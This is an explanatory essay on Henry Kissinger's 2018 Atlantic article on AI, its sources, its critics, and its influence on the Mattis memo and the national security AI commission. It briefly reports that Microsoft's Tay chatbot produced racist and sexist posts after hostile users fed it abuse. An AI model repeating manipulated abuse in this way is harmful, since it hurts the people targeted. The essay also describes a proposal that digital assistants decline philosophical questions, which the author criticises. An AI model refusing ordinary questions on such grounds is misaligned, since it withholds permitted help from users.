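# Henry Kissinger's 2018 essay on artificial intelligence, "How the Enlightenment Ends"

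## From a talk about Go to the 2018 essay: what Kissinger argued

Henry Kissinger (1923–2023) was a German-born American historian and diplomat who served as national security adviser and secretary of state under Presidents Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford. He remained controversial all his life. His friend Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, recalls in Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025) that Kissinger spent some of his last years considering how technology might warp people's understanding of reality.

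"How the Enlightenment Ends" appeared in the June 2018 issue of The Atlantic, around Kissinger's 95th birthday. He used "the Enlightenment" to mean the period in which human reason replaced religious doctrine as the main way of explaining the world. He argued that artificial intelligence could end that period, and that the United States had hardly begun to think about it. He said he was an outsider to the technology and traced his interest in it to a single talk.

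### The talk

In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, Kissinger writes that he heard the talk at a "conference on transatlantic issues" three years earlier. He was about to skip the session on AI, but the start of the presentation made him stay. The speaker described a computer program that would soon challenge international champions at the board game Go. The speaker insisted that nobody could have programmed this ability in advance, and said the machine had trained itself through practice.

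Kissinger named neither the conference nor the speaker. The best candidate for the conference is the Bilderberg meeting of 11–14 June 2015 in Telfs, Austria. Bilderberg is an annual private gathering of politicians, executives and academics from Europe and North America. The German broadcaster DW reported that the organisers' topics that year included AI. Vindobona's *Bilderberg 2015* (2015) counts 133 participants. They included Kissinger, Schmidt and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind, the London laboratory that was then building a Go program.

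Kissinger later told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that the conference took place in 2016, according to *Henry Kissinger speaks at College of Computing celebration* (2019), a report in the student newspaper The Tech. TIME's *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade*, an interview with him and Schmidt, also gives 2016 and identifies the conference as Bilderberg. But the 2016 meeting opened in Dresden on 9 June, three months after DeepMind's program had beaten one of the world's best players in public, so a speaker there could hardly have said that such a match would happen in the near future. The year 2015 fits both the order of events and the essay's "three years ago".

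Hassabis is the obvious guess for the speaker, since Kissinger wrote of the program as the speaker's own machine. Fortune's *What to know about the Bilderberg Group's secret annual meeting* (2016) notes that Bilderberg runs under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The inference that Hassabis was the speaker is therefore weaker than the inference that the meeting was Bilderberg, which is strong.

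Kissinger's part in the story also changed. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), he recalled that he was trying to avoid the talk when Schmidt, whom he did not know very well, stood in the doorway and urged him back in. The two had met at an earlier Bilderberg conference. In *Episode 1*, a podcast from SCSP, the policy group he chairs, Schmidt recounts that Kissinger asked him why Google's results were so bad, accepted an invitation to visit the company in 2008, and told its assembled staff that Google was a threat to civilization. Kissinger explained to TIME that one company could supply information and adjust it to what the public wanted or found plausible, "so the truth became relative". The 2018 essay uses almost the same words, so part of its argument is a decade older than the essay and began with search engines.

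After the talk, Kissinger organised informal discussions with people from technology and the humanities. Schmidt set up seminars of four or five people every three or four weeks. Kissinger was less interested in the engineering than in AI's place in history, a subject he had pursued since his 300-page undergraduate thesis, "The Meaning of History". Schmidt said in *The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts* that Kissinger thought people were wrong to discuss AI as just a technology, and that he compared its arrival to the beginning of the Renaissance.

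### How AlphaGo and AlphaZero learned

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A game can unfold in far too many ways for a computer to check them all, so DeepMind's program, AlphaGo, used neural networks to narrow the search. A neural network is a program that adjusts millions of internal numbers until its outputs match a set of examples. DeepMind's engineers first trained one on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it could predict the next human move a little over half the time. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training adjusted its numbers to favour moves that led to wins. Those games also supplied the examples for a second network, which estimated the chance of winning from any given position. During a match, the first network proposed moves, AlphaGo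 explored replies and counter-replies, and the second network, along with quick simulated games, scored the resulting positions.

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, 4–1 in Seoul on 9–15 March 2016, and Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0 in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017. In the second game in Seoul, AlphaGo's 37th move made no sense to the Korean experts. Schmidt, who was there, recalls in the SCSP podcast that he asked the engineers, and they said the program was keeping its chance of winning above 50%. AlphaGo did estimate its chance of winning, but it looked for the highest chance it could find rather than just staying above 50%. It did not take style or the margin of victory into account.

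AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in December 2017, learned without any human games. It started with the rules and random moves, and improved only by playing against itself. The same method worked for chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). A diarist for the London Review of Books, writing about a research conference where Hassabis spoke, reported that after four hours AlphaZero could defeat Stockfish, the best rival chess program.

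This makes one passage of the essay puzzling. Kissinger has the speaker describe a computer that received Go's basic rules and then played innumerable games against itself. That description fits AlphaZero, or its Go-only forerunner AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, better than the AlphaGo of 2016, which began by imitating people. Neither of the later programs existed in June 2015, so he probably read the later program back into the earlier talk. He confused the programs again at MIT, where, The Tech reported, he marvelled that AlphaGo had found a new style of chess, a game it did not play. The mistake does only limited damage to his argument, because AlphaZero existed by the time he published. But his first alarm was about machines that acquire knowledge "by processes particular to themselves", and the program that prompted it had first learned from human players.

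### From the printing press to the internet

Kissinger's argument starts with the printing press, the 15th-century invention that he thought had most altered modern history. He wrote that it let the search for empirical knowledge displace religious doctrine, so that an Age of Reason gradually succeeded an Age of Religion, and that the ideas of the Age of Reason shaped the present world order. He covered this history in a paragraph, without evidence, and left out obvious complications. Printers also produced Bibles and the pamphlets of the Reformation, and some two centuries separate Gutenberg's press from the Enlightenment as historians usually date it. Kissinger needed the comparison to support only a fairly modest claim, that a change in how people store and spread knowledge can change what they accept as an explanation. That claim is plausible, but it does not show that AI will have an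 effect of the same size.

Kissinger treated the internet as an intermediate stage on the way to AI. Its users, he wrote, retrieve and manipulate information more than they ask what it means. They seldom consult history or philosophy, and they want information that serves an immediate practical need. Search algorithms learn to predict each person's preferences and tailor results to them, and other parties can use those predictions for political or commercial ends. Social media exposes people to the opinions of so many others that they have little of the solitude in which, he thought, convictions form. Political campaigns can target very small groups with particular grievances, and leaders under pressure from all these groups lose the time to reflect.

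Kissinger gave more reasoning here than in the passage on printing, because he explained how several of these effects could arise. Personalised results can weaken a shared sense of what is true, and narrow targeting can break up a consensus on priorities. But he offered no measurements and no comparison with how people read, voted or reflected before the internet, so a reader who doubts the complaint gets little reason to change their mind.

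### Means and ends

Kissinger based his claim that AI is something new on a distinction between AI and automation. In automation, which "deals with means", people set an objective and a machine reaches it more efficiently. AI, he wrote, "deals with ends" and "establishes its own objectives". He also called AI "inherently unstable" because its achievements are partly its own work, and said it constantly takes in new data and revises itself.

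Kissinger stated that AI sets its own objectives without arguing for it, and his main example, AlphaGo, counts against it. DeepMind's engineers gave the program its objective, which was to win at Go, and the program found the moves to achieve it. It also wasn't in constant flux during a match, since the engineers had finished training its networks beforehand. Later in the essay, Kissinger described AI as knowing only one purpose, to win, and as likely to win any game "assigned to it", which is hard to reconcile with a machine that chooses its own goals. He and his co-authors reversed the claim in 2019.

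A weaker version of the argument holds. When a system finds its own route to a goal, the people who set the goal may not foresee that route and may have to live with choices they never made. The essay's driverless car illustrates this better than Go does. No programmer can anticipate every situation on the road, so the car must in some sense judge. Kissinger took a stock dilemma, a car that must hit either a grandparent or a child, and asked which it would choose, why, and whether it could explain itself. He imagined that a truthful car would answer either that it did not know, because it followed mathematical principles, or that a human would not understand. He also predicted that driverless cars would probably be prevalent within a decade.

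At MIT the following year, he returned to the subject of cars and asked how some of them learn to inch forward at a stoplight. "Where do they learn that?" he said. The Tech explained in brackets that either engineers program cars to do it or the cars learn it from data on human drivers. Both are ordinary sources, but Kissinger tended to treat behaviour that no one had explicitly programmed as if it had no source, and much of the language about ends seems to depend on that.

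### The three concerns

Kissinger granted that AI would bring extraordinary benefits to medicine, clean energy and other fields. He then set out three worries.

One of Kissinger's concerns was that AI may achieve unintended results. He thought a system was more likely to misread its instructions because it lacks context than to turn on its makers, as in science fiction. His example was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 to make friendly conversation in the manner of a 19-year-old girl. It soon produced racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Kissinger blamed the machine's inability to define "friendly" and "reasonable". This explanation is incomplete, because hostile users had deliberately fed Tay abuse and exploited its habit of repeating what they wrote. He acknowledged that some technologists blamed a poor design, but replied that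 the case still exposed a real ambiguity, since people themselves do not agree on what counts as offensive. This is a good reply, because an instruction that relies on a shared understanding will go wrong in a system that lacks it, whoever exploits the gap. He then asked whether small deviations might cascade into "catastrophic departures", but he left this as a question, and one failed chatbot could not have settled it.

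Kissinger's second concern was that AI might change human thought and values even when it does exactly what people want. Go players, he wrote, had traditionally sought both to win and to learn strategies that might apply elsewhere in life. AlphaGo's only purpose was to win, and it learned by making small mathematical adjustments to its algorithms, without concepts. He concluded that AI had "changed both the game's nature and its impact".

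Kissinger's premises are sound, but his conclusion goes further than they support. A program's focus on winning does not determine what people value in Go, and he cited no player who had stopped looking for wisdom in the game. His conclusion would hold only if players began copying the machine's moves without understanding them or came to care only about the result. He partly recognized the other possibility when he asked whether humans could learn the new moves now that "a new master" had demonstrated them. If they can, the machine has enriched the game. He also left open whether a single-minded drive to prevail is characteristic of all AI, and whether children should learn values by talking to "untethered algorithms".

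Kissinger also expected AI to make mistakes faster than humans do, and bigger ones, because it speeds up the trial and error by which people reach decisions. But faster trial and error means faster correction too, so the argument has to assume that the errors do their harm before anyone can undo them, which is true of a missile launch but mostly not of a board game. He also argued that programmers cannot solve the problem by requiring outcomes to be "ethical" or "reasonable", since whole academic disciplines have grown out of humanity's failure to agree on what those words mean. This is one of the few complete arguments in the essay. It counts against relying on the word "ethical" alone, but less against ruling out particular harms one at a time, much as legislators do.

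The third concern was opacity, meaning that AI may reach the intended goal and be unable to explain how. Kissinger expected systems to find solutions that differ from those humans would choose, and asked whether they could then explain, in terms a person can follow, why their solutions were best. The 37th move in Seoul illustrates this, although he did not use it as an example. The engineers could report an estimated chance of winning, but that number does not explain why the move was good in the terms a Go player would want, such as territory, threats and weak groups.

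He then extended the point to whole civilisations, each of which had its own way of explaining the world: religion in the Middle Ages, reason in the Enlightenment, history in the 19th century and ideology in the 20th. He asked what would become of human consciousness if AI surpassed its power to explain the world, and societies could no longer interpret their world in terms that meant something to them. He called this the most difficult and most important question about the world to come, but did not answer it. The title states as fact what he poses, at the essay's central point, only as a question. He was firmer three years later, when he spoke to the Council on Foreign Relations and contrasted the Enlightenment, in which reason dominated perception, with a time in which people obtain "extraordinary results" without knowing how they come about. The essay also leaves open several practical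 questions about who is responsible for what an AI does, how courts should assign liability, and whether human law can keep pace.

### Computing without thinking

Kissinger suggested that "artificial intelligence" may be the wrong name. The machines can solve problems that once required human thought, but he wrote that they do so through "unprecedented memorization and computation". Because they are better than humans at both, they will probably win any game people give them. For humans, though, games "are about thinking" as well as winning. He concluded that people who treat a mathematical process as if it were a thought process, and either try to imitate it or simply accept its results, risk losing the capacity that has been "the essence of human cognition".

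The argument assumes that people keep the ability to think by thinking. A chess player who works out why a sacrifice succeeds understands chess better afterward, while one who copies the move from a machine gets an equally good position but learns nothing. If the same happened in medicine, law, strategy and politics, a society could get better answers while fewer people were able to judge them. Kissinger had raised this kind of loss, usually called deskilling, earlier in the essay, where he wrote that "the most ominous concern" was that AI might master certain skills so quickly and completely that human competence dwindles.

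Kissinger's description of the machines is the weak part of his argument. "Memorization" describes AlphaGo poorly, because Go has vastly more positions than any computer could store, and the program had to evaluate positions that neither it nor anyone else had encountered before. The word is also hard to reconcile with his earlier statement that AI makes "strategic judgments about the future". Whether such judgments amount to thinking depends on a definition he never gave. But his warning does not depend on denying that machines think, because even if they do, people who let them do all the thinking would still fall out of practice. Kissinger could have dropped his claim about what machines are and kept his claim about what people may lose. That second claim depends on how people use the systems, and researchers can test it.

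Kissinger then turned to AlphaZero, which in a few hours of self-play, with no human data, had reached a standard of chess that had taken humans 1,500 years. He took its speed as a sign of what was coming and asked where AI would be in five years. He also framed his forecast about human cognition in general as a question. One program's progress at a game with fixed rules and a clear winner is weak evidence for such a broad forecast.

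### A technology in search of a philosophy

Kissinger thought hardly anyone was working on these problems, and he blamed the division of labour. Scientists and companies had strong incentives to push discoveries further but little incentive to understand them. Philosophers and other humanists, who had helped to shape earlier ideas of world order, did not know how AI worked or were overawed by it. Governments looked at its uses in security and intelligence. He repeated the complaint at MIT in 2019, saying that technology was "way ahead of the humanists".

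Kissinger argued that the Enlightenment began with philosophical insights that a new technology then spread, whereas the present had produced "a potentially dominating technology in search of a guiding philosophy". This conflicts with the essay's beginning, where printing comes first and makes the Age of Reason possible. On that account the earlier age also had its technology before its philosophy, and Kissinger might have taken some comfort from the fact that the ideas did arrive, if slowly. In 2021 he gave TIME a better version of the argument, which does not depend on whether the press or the philosophers came first. He said that Galileo and other pioneers had to test their thinking against a prevailing philosophy based on faith, whereas today's technologists face no dominant view, so nobody makes them fit their inventions into a larger picture.

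The essay ends with two requests. The first is that AI developers, who Kissinger said were as inexperienced in politics and philosophy as he was in technology, ask themselves some of his questions and build the answers into their engineering. The second is that the US government "consider a presidential commission of eminent thinkers to help develop a national vision". He wrote that other countries had made AI a major national project, while the United States had not systematically explored the technology's scope or studied its implications. He wanted that work to be a high national priority, above all relating AI to "humanistic traditions".

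Neither request goes into detail. Kissinger did not say who should sit on the commission, what powers or deadline it should have, or which of his many questions it should take up first. His wording does show that he wanted a commission of thinkers, appointed by a president, to produce a vision. Two months later Congress created its own commission, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

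## Reception and use in Washington, 2018 to 2021

### Early readers

Some of the first readers judged the essay by its author. On 18 May 2018 the technology writer Cory Doctorow introduced Kissinger to the readers of Boing Boing (2018) as a war criminal who was worried about AI. Doctorow thought the essay's ideas were years out of date, and that nearly everyone already accepted the one real problem it raised, that people cannot follow the reasoning of machine-learning models. He was more worried about companies that use computer-crime and copyright law to stop outsiders from examining their algorithms, and wrote that Kissinger had "mistaken a metaphor about corporate dominance for a prediction about machine dominance". This is unfair in one respect, since Kissinger had set aside the science-fiction scenario of machines in revolt. But Doctorow had noticed a real gap in the essay, which discusses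 systems that are opaque because nobody understands them but not systems that are opaque because their owners won't let anyone look.

Carone (2018) made a more technical objection in *Why Henry Kissinger--or Anyone Else--Shouldn't Fear AI*, a post on Scientific American's blog network. Timothy Carone, who taught at the University of Notre Dame's business school, pointed out that the rules of chess and Go never change, whereas the rules of insurance claims or supply chains change constantly. He asked readers to imagine chess with one set of rules in Chicago on Tuesdays and another in Moscow on Thursdays. A program's success at ordinary chess would be little evidence of how it would cope with that version. The objection counts against Kissinger's forecast from AlphaZero but not against his worry about opacity, which Carone more or less shared. After a fatal self-driving car crash in Tempe,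 Arizona, he noted, the car could supply data about its operation but could not explain why it had crashed. Carone also feared that a former secretary of state would reach policymakers whom scientists could not. The essay had already gone to the president by then, though the public did not yet know it.

In October 2018, Axios' *Will AI make us dumb?* collected responses to the essay from half a dozen people in different fields. Daniel Weld, who studied human-computer interaction at the University of Washington, worried that human abilities might atrophy, but thought machines were more likely to advise people than to take over their complex decisions. Darrin McMahon, a historian of the Enlightenment at Dartmouth, also expected people to get "dumber in some ways". He added that the Enlightenment had prized a calculating kind of reason at which computers excel, and that people would have to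 look elsewhere for something to live for. Andrew Ng, the founder of Google Brain, said AI was still a tool, like a calculator. The Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber advised people not to rely blindly on autonomous systems, because the people who use them remain morally responsible.

Axios read Kissinger as writing about artificial general intelligence, a future system that could think like a human in many fields, and some of those interviewed found his worry far-fetched for that reason. But most of his examples already existed, and deskilling requires only a machine good enough at one task that people stop practising it. Deskilling would also make Shieber's advice harder to follow, since it takes skill to know when a machine is wrong. A hostile blog post, World of Weird Things' *Henry Kissinger's misplaced warnings about artificial intelligence* (2018), offered doctors as a counterexample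 because they had not simply accepted the output of IBM's cancer-treatment system. This is some evidence that people don't trust machines blindly, but those doctors had learned medicine without the system, so it doesn't show what would happen to a generation that learned with it.

Other readers just passed the essay on. The GovLab, a governance and technology research group, reposted part of it on 19 May. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, an AI safety group at the University of California, Berkeley, listed the essay in its news on 1 June with a one-sentence description that misspelled Kissinger's name. The listing is not evidence that the centre agreed with him.

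### Yuk Hui's reply

The philosopher Yuk Hui, who came to philosophy from science and technology, wrote a much longer reply, *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?* (2019), for the art and theory journal e-flux. He asked why more capable machines should mean the end of the Enlightenment, and why Kissinger, after announcing that end, closed by urging the United States to make AI a national priority.

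Hui read the essay as claiming, on the surface, that a technology rooted in Enlightenment thought was displacing the philosophy behind it. He also connected it to Kissinger's undergraduate thesis, which dealt partly with Oswald Spengler, the German writer who saw civilisations as organisms that grow and die. In the thesis, Kissinger wrote that no civilisation had yet been permanent. Hui inferred that Kissinger saw the Enlightenment as one more passing stage in the history of the West. The thesis is nearly 70 years older than the essay, but Hui's reading fits Kissinger's habit of thinking in successive ages.

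Hui also used Spengler to discuss geopolitics. In 1931 Spengler complained that the "white" peoples had been wrong to teach their technical knowledge to everyone else, citing Japan, which had defeated Russia in the war of 1904–05. Hui rejected Spengler's outlook but thought he had noticed a real dilemma. European powers used ships, maps and weapons to spread their ideas, and so made their own history the timeline against which other societies measured progress. Once other countries had mastered the technology, however, the West lost its monopoly and had to compete. By 2018 China was the obvious competitor, which suggests an answer to Hui's question about national priority.

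Hui mainly disagreed with Kissinger's claim that the Enlightenment has ended. He argued that technology embodies a kind of rationality, so the Enlightenment continues in another form wherever technology spreads. Kissinger had described a technology in search of a philosophy, but Hui thought modern technology had become its own philosophy. He also faulted Kissinger for treating the Enlightenment as purely intellectual when it was also political, and for directing computer scientists to history and philosophy without specifying whose.

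Hui did not hold this position throughout. In the same article he wrote that technology had "ended or accomplished" the Enlightenment and created a need for a new guiding philosophy, which is close to what Kissinger had said. The dispute is therefore partly about what "Enlightenment" means. If it is a set of methods, such as calculation and classification, then machines extend it. Kissinger seems to have meant people using their own reason, which could decline while the methods flourished.

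Hui proposed changing technology's direction rather than slowing it down or pushing it faster along its present course. He pointed out that velocity includes direction as well as speed, so a thing can also accelerate by turning. He thought new directions could come from "cosmotechnics", the idea that a people's technology grows out of its particular place and its view of the cosmos. He wanted many such traditions to shape modern technology, which he called technodiversity, instead of every country having to race along a single line of development. He had begun this project in a 2016 book on China. He warned that appeals to local tradition can turn into nationalism, and he wanted people to take over AI and give it a different frame rather than give it up.

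Hui described no AI system built along these lines, so it is hard to tell what an engineer or a government would do differently. He also said little about opacity and nothing about the loss of particular skills. But he was right to be curious about the essay's call for a national effort, because that was the part that had appealed to the Pentagon.

### The Mattis memo

James Mattis, a retired Marine general and President Trump's first defence secretary, had been thinking about AI before the essay appeared. In February 2018 he told reporters that AI had made him doubt his own theories of warfare, according to The Star's *Artificial intelligence poses questions for nature of war* (2018). In May he sent Trump a memo asking for a national AI strategy.

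The memo was not publicly known until the New York Times reported on it on 26 August. According to Edwards's summary of the report, *James Mattis Asks White House to Develop National AI Strategy* (2018), Mattis wanted the United States to keep up with the plans of China and other countries, and he asked for a presidential commission. VentureBeat noted that he quoted Kissinger's article. Innaiyaveli's *Artificial Tidings Is Directly A Pentagon Priority. Volition Silicon Valley Help?* (2018), a garbled repost of the Times report, adds that Mattis enclosed a copy of the article with a four-paragraph note. Because the note was so short, he probably relied on Kissinger's article for much of the argument.

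Mattis borrowed the phrase "transformation of the human condition" from Kissinger's complaint that governments were more likely to look into AI's uses for security and intelligence than to explore the transformation it had begun to produce. Kissinger saw that transformation as something to understand and possibly to fear, and had warned a few paragraphs earlier that AI might diminish the human condition. Mattis treated it as a contest that a country could win, telling Trump that a commission could inspire a "whole of country" effort, in the wording MeriTalk gives, and make the United States a leader in both defence and this broader transformation.

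Mattis had some basis for this reading, since Kissinger had himself compared the United States with other countries. Like Kissinger, Mattis looked beyond defence. But he left out Kissinger's doubt about whether the transformation was good, at least in the passages that reporters quoted.

### Did the essay lead to the commission?

Mattis asked for a commission in May, and Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in August. The order of events suggests that the two were not connected.

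| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 March 2018 | Representative Elise Stefanik introduces a bill for a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence |
| 9 May 2018 | Senators Joni Ernst and Catherine Cortez Masto introduce a Senate version |
| 10 May 2018 | The White House announces a select committee on AI to advise it on research and development |
| By 18 May 2018 | Kissinger's essay appears online |
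| Later in May 2018 | Mattis sends his memo |
| 13 August 2018 | Trump signs the defence act that creates the NSCAI |
| January 2019 | The list of the NSCAI's 15 members is complete |
| March 2021 | The NSCAI publishes its final report |

Congress had the name, the idea and much of the wording for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence before Kissinger's essay came out. Stefanik's text, which Bill Sponsor's *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018) reproduces, already contained most of the topics in the final act. The Senate version died in committee, according to LegiScan's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018), but the final act adopted its plan for choosing members. Stefanik had wanted 11 members, all chosen by the defence secretary and the armed services committees. The Senate plan had 15, and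 the commerce secretary and the leaders of the commerce and intelligence committees also made appointments.

The drafters did change the text between spring and August, but in the opposite direction to the one Kissinger wanted. Stefanik's bill and the Senate version, the *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018), both asked the commission to consider the ethics of AI's future applications in general. The final act covered only the ethics of applications "related to national security and defense". It also dropped privacy, which both bills had listed, and workers displaced by machines, which the Senate version had included. If the essay had influenced the drafters, the list would probably have grown broader.

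Mattis's support may still have helped the provision along over the summer. But he had asked Trump in a memo for a presidential commission, and Trump did not set one up. In February 2019, after Mattis had left office, Trump signed an executive order on maintaining American leadership in AI, which was closer to the strategy Mattis had requested. China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 is enough to explain the order without the essay. The essay's influence is well documented only as far as the memo, for which it gave Mattis a phrase, a famous name to cite and very likely the idea of a presidential commission.

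### The commission Congress created

Kissinger had wanted a president to appoint eminent thinkers. Papers that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) filed when it sued the NSCAI for its records, collected in EPIC's *Index of Exhibits* (2020), show that two cabinet secretaries and the senior Republicans and Democrats on six congressional committees chose its members. Many of the members were eminent, but none was there as a philosopher or historian. Eric Schmidt, by then Kissinger's friend and soon his co-author, became chairman, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, became vice chairman. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz directed Microsoft's research labs, and Andrew Moore headed AI at Google's cloud division. Most of the others came from research institutes, technology investment or government, among them Chris Darby, head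 of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies.

Congress built the NSCAI around the narrow focus on security that Kissinger had complained about. The law directed the commission to consider how the United States could advance AI "to comprehensively address the national security and defense needs" of the country, and provided up to $10 million from the defence budget. The commissioners set up four working groups. The name of one, "Preparing Our Citizens for an AI Future", suggested Kissinger's subject, but its task was to build a workforce for national security. The commissioners came closer to his concerns with a special project on ethics, for which they planned to consult ethicists from universities, companies and government. The law also required them to study the laws of war and the risk that military AI could escalate conflicts.

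The commission also worked largely in private. EPIC counted 13 meetings and more than 100 briefings in the first six months, none of them open to the public. This was consistent with Kissinger's proposal, which had not asked for public hearings, but a closed body is badly placed to develop a vision that a whole nation will share. In October 2020 the Future of Life Institute (2020) and two other organisations, one of them the Berkeley centre that had listed the essay, praised the commission's papers on the pandemic and urged it to cover infectious disease and other non-traditional threats in its final report.

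The commission's reports followed its remit. CSET's *Worth Knowing*, a newsletter from a Georgetown University research centre, summarised the interim report of November 2019 as a call for more public research money, wider use of AI in national security, recruitment of talent, protection of the US technological advantage and cooperation with other countries. CSIS advertised a May 2021 discussion of the final report, with Schmidt and a fellow commissioner, as a session on how the country could keep its technological lead (*National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021).

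### Kissinger before the commission

Kissinger put his questions to the NSCAI at its conference in Washington on 5 November 2019, the day after the commission's interim report came out. Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security adviser, interviewed him. At the same event, CSET noted, Senator Chuck Schumer proposed investing $100 billion in AI and other new technologies.

According to Gizmodo's *Henry Kissinger Warns That AI Will Fundamentally Alter Human Consciousness*, Kissinger said he had become convinced that AI would bring "a change in human consciousness, like the Enlightenment", and added, "That's why I'm here." The comparison is milder than the title of his 2018 essay, since a change like the Enlightenment need not end the Enlightenment. He said he was not arguing against AI and that it might even "save us". But he thought officials still treated AI as one more technical advance,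 and that computer scientists had not worked out what it would mean for people to live among automatic actions they cannot explain.

Much of the conversation was about war, where Kissinger was more specific than in the essay and made an argument that a national security commission could use. A state can show a rival its missiles, he argued, but it cannot put a secret AI capability "on the table", and the victim of an attack may not know for a while where it came from. That makes it harder to threaten or reassure an enemy, so governments would have to rethink arms control. He still expected algorithms to enter military decisions, and wanted planners to test in war games how far to rely on them. He compared the danger to the start of the First World War, when a series of logical steps led to consequences that nobody had wanted.

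### Later bodies

The better-known later federal efforts do not match Kissinger's proposal either. In 2022 the commerce secretary appointed a National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee to advise the president. Its remit was broader than the NSCAI's and included workers and civil rights, but the president did not choose its members and Congress had not asked it to consider what AI does to human understanding. President Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024 was a strategy with no commission behind it. Jake Sullivan, who then held Kissinger's old post of national security adviser, presented it in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024) as the country's first strategy for harnessing AI's power and managing its risks. He said the country needed new capabilities, tools and doctrine so that AI would work for American interests and values "and not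 against us".

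## The 2019 essay with Schmidt and Huttenlocher, and what followed

### How the three came to write together

Kissinger had already published a second essay on AI when he appeared before the commission in November 2019. He wrote *The Metamorphosis*, which came out in The Atlantic that August, with Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher. Huttenlocher, a computer scientist, had founded Cornell Tech, a graduate campus in New York, and was the first dean of MIT's new college of computing.

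Kissinger's friendship with Schmidt went back to the Bilderberg meeting where he complained about Google's search results, and to the visit when he gave a speech calling the company a threat to civilization. In SCSP's *A Conversation with Dr. Eric Schmidt*, Schmidt says that the staff loved the speech because it suddenly made them more important. The Sociable's *'Google is a threat to civilization'* (2019) quotes Kissinger calling it the beginning of their friendship. He told TIME that Schmidt had invited him to show him that Google's engineers put some thought into which results people saw. He came to see that, but he still feared the company.

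Kissinger told TIME that he and Schmidt brought in Huttenlocher at the end of their seminars, for his great technical competence, to see how they could write down their ideas. The three then met every Sunday afternoon for a year.

### "The Metamorphosis"

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher presented their essay as a list of questions, and started with AlphaZero, the program that had taught itself chess. DeepMind had published a full account of it in December 2018. Some of its moves looked wrong to human experts. Kissinger and his co-authors noted that those experts were now studying the moves to improve their own play, which partly answers his 2018 question about whether people could learn from the machine. But they were more interested in what "reality" AlphaZero had explored. A fairly plain answer is that it explored the games that the rules of chess allow, of which people had tried only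 a tiny share.

"The Metamorphosis" compared AI to the oracle of Delphi, the ancient Greek shrine whose priestess gave cryptic answers that visitors had to interpret. AI systems struggle to explain their solutions, so people have to interpret those too. The comparison conveys people's dependence well, but it is misleading about what is obscure. The oracle's answers were themselves ambiguous. In Herodotus's story, it told King Croesus that he would destroy a great empire if he went to war, and he didn't realise that the empire was his own. AlphaZero's chess moves are clear, and anyone can test them by playing on, but it doesn't give the reasons for them.

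The essay then turned to war. Under nuclear deterrence, a government refrains from attacking because it expects to be destroyed in retaliation. This requires both sides to be rational and to know roughly what weapons the other has. Arms-control agreements added monitoring, partly to keep a false alarm from starting a war. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher argued that AI undermines all this. A state can develop weapons and tactics in simulations that its rivals cannot observe, and it gains an advantage from their ignorance. Arms control requires disclosure, which would end that advantage, so each side has a reason to keep its capabilities secret. Fear of the unknown may then tempt one of them to strike first. The three writers thought this might lead to "absolute insecurity". The only precaution they named was being able to disconnect an AI from its network.

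Opacity means something different in this argument than it did in 2018, when Kissinger was writing about systems whose reasons nobody can follow. Here, a government hides a system that it may understand perfectly well. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher did not distinguish the two problems. They can compound each other, since a general who doesn't understand his own system can't reassure an enemy about it.

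They also did not show how secret AI would break deterrence. States kept plenty of secrets during the Cold War, and deterrence held because each side was confident that enough of its missiles, especially those on submarines, would survive a first strike. Secret AI would break deterrence only by destroying that confidence, for example by finding the submarines. Their point about treaties is stronger, because a treaty needs something that both sides can check. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, also examined what makes military AI hard to control, but they also proposed steps that could improve the chances of future agreements.

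The essay's other main example was the digital companion. Google Home and Amazon's Alexa were already in millions of homes, and many lonely old people treated them as friends. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher expected such devices to learn their owners' preferences, tailor their answers and become more intimate, until people felt emotions for them that the devices could not return. They wrote that children in many parts of the world might come to get most of their conversation and knowledge from a companion rather than from parents, friends or teachers. A child could learn a great deal from a teacher who is always available, but the same software could narrow what the child encounters and suppress new or challenging ideas. Kissinger and his co-authors asked whether AI would need an equivalent of approved school textbooks.

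In 2018 Kissinger wrote little on this subject beyond a question about "untethered algorithms". The 2019 essay explains how the harm could occur, but its only evidence is that people name their robot vacuum cleaners and prize their phones.

Near the end, the authors listed several measures that they had discussed, without endorsing any of them:

- having digital assistants decline philosophical questions, above all questions about what is real
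- requiring a human to take part in high-stakes pattern recognition, such as reading X-rays
- building simulations in which AI can practise working out what "ethical" or "reasonable" means in different situations
- auditing AI and correcting it when it gets human values wrong
- founding a field of AI ethics, modelled on bioethics

The simulations partly answer Kissinger's own objection that nobody can define "reasonable", since a system might learn the word from cases, as people do. The first idea is odd coming from him, because he had complained that internet users seldom consult philosophy. It would also require somebody to decide which of a child's questions counted as philosophical. The list omits the presidential commission he had asked for in 2018. By the time the 2019 essay appeared, Schmidt was chairing a commission created by Congress.

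### Does AI set its own goals?

The 2019 essay cites the 2018 essay with approval but contradicts it on a central point. Kissinger had written that AI "establishes its own objectives". In 2019, he and his co-authors wrote that it "does not have independently developed intent or goals", without mentioning the change. They summarised the earlier essay as being about the "growing transfer of judgment from human beings to machines", which is a better thesis than Kissinger's original one about means and ends.

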